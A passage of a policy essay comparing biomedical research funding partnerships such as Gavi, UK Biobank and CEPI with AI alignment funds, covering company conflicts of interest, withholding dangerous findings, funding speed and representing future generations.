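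Funders risk favouring problems they can measure. The Grand Challenges board concentrated on infections partly because scientists already understood their causes, and an AI safety fund could similarly neglect deception if it is harder to score than simple mistakes. A fund could guard against this by reserving some money for problems nobody can yet measure. Funders can also keep working together without a defined endpoint, as UK Biobank and the India Alliance show.

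### Companies as funders, suppliers and subjects

Biomedical partnerships also involve companies with conflicting interests. Vaccine makers sit on Gavi's board, and drug companies paid for much of UK Biobank's data. But UK Biobank's blood samples came from volunteers, so the drug companies couldn't take them away from other scientists. An alignment researcher, by contrast, often needs access to a model that the company controls, and may discover that the model is dangerous.

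Anthropic backs the Alignment Project, makes models that researchers study and, according to Transformer, supplies the project with computing resources. A company in all three roles could respond to an unwelcome finding by giving less money the next year, withdrawing access or objecting to publication.

The fund also depends on the companies much more than they depend on it. DIGIT called the £27 million a "rounding error" beside the trillions going into AI development, and noted that OpenAI was close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion. Comparing the fund with that valuation is a little unfair, because a company can't spend its valuation. Still, if OpenAI withdrew, the Alignment Project would lose about a fifth of its funding, and the saving would make very little difference to OpenAI's finances.

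OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that the grant does not influence the selection process and only lets AISI fund more of the projects it had already vetted. This is fairly convincing for the first round, because experts had reviewed the proposals before OpenAI's money arrived. It is less convincing for any later round, because AISI will presumably want OpenAI to give again, and its staff could start avoiding topics awkward for OpenAI without being asked.

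A safety fund would do better to separate companies' roles by contract than to refuse their money. Even if it refused the money, researchers would still need the companies' models, and OpenAI itself says that outsiders often struggle to do research that depends on such access. Under the contract, a company that gives money would have no say over grants. If it also supplied a model, it would have to promise access for the whole project, whatever the results, and could delay publication only for the set period it needs to fix a flaw.

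AISI could support those promises because its priority access to leading models might let it run an experiment itself if a company refused. But the British government isn't neutral either. It wants AI adoption for economic reasons, and in its launch announcement it described alignment as a way to remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption". Charities and foreign governments on the board would therefore be a useful check on AISI as well as on the companies.

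### Findings that are dangerous to publish

The human genome sequence was safe to publish, but some AI safety results would help criminals. SecureBio, another of the AI Safety Fund's grantees, tests whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Publishing every test and successful answer could give an attacker useful instructions, so a rule like the Bermuda Principles would be reckless for that project.

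UK Biobank's vetting of researchers is a better model here, but the April 2026 listings showed that vetting isn't enough. A safety fund that shares dangerous results would also need to check users' exports from the start.

Most alignment research doesn't carry this risk. The Alignment Project funds work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science. A theorem about incentives, for example, is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. Openness could therefore be the default, with a small committee to approve exceptions.

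The harder problem is that a company could call a result dangerous when it is only embarrassing. AISI expects that projects with venture capital may face extra limits because of commercial information, which makes it even harder to tell dangerous results from embarrassing ones. The committee should therefore exclude employees of the affected company and reject commercial harm as a reason for secrecy. It could also announce each time it withholds a result, so that outsiders at least know how often this happens, and set a date to reconsider the decision.

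### Slow money and fast models

Gavi and CEPI raise money in five-year rounds, but an AI model can become outdated in months. The Alignment Project was quicker but still slow for its field. It opened on 30 July 2025 and planned to tell applicants the results by 19 November, but it did not announce the grants until February 2026. A two-year project that started then would finish more than two and a half years after the call opened, and the model it studied might no longer be in use.

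One lesson is to raise money before choosing projects, as CEPI did before COVID-19. A safety fund could reserve some money for urgent questions about new models and let a small committee approve grants within weeks.

A fund can also keep a list of good proposals it couldn't afford. OpenAI's late gift was useful because AISI already had proposals that experts had reviewed. Forty-one shortlisted proposals did not win grants in the first round. Some were surely too weak, but a new donor could fund the best of the others without waiting for another call for proposals.

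For longer grants, funders can choose research that should stay useful when models change. OpenAI argued for supporting work that would matter even if today's leading methods stopped improving as expected. One of the 60 projects that fits this description is by Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, who are using the economics of incentives to design rules that might apply to many kinds of AI system. But very general theory may never help anyone build a safer AI system. A fund probably needs short grants for tests of current models and longer ones for theory.

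### People who are not born yet

The Global Fund reserves a board seat for people affected by the three diseases it fights, and they can complain if a policy hurts them. Many of the people a future AI disaster might harm haven't been born, so they can't elect a representative or say whether they approve of a grant.

Gavi has a milder version of this problem, because the infants who receive its vaccines can't speak for themselves. Health ministers speak for them, and parents can object if a minister does it badly. A board member who claimed to speak for people living in 2100 could support almost any position, and none of those people could object.

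The best reply is to give every board member a written duty to consider long-term harm and make the board explain its decisions publicly. This is weaker than a vote, but it avoids giving one person authority that nobody can check. People alive today also have strong reasons to prevent a disaster in their own lifetimes, so a board that served them well would fund much of the same research.

The two groups' interests differ most over research that may take decades to produce results. Such research is easy to cut when budgets are tight, but governments could protect it with long-term commitments like those behind Gavi's vaccine bonds. Even without bonds, a later minister would have to break an agreement to stop the payments.
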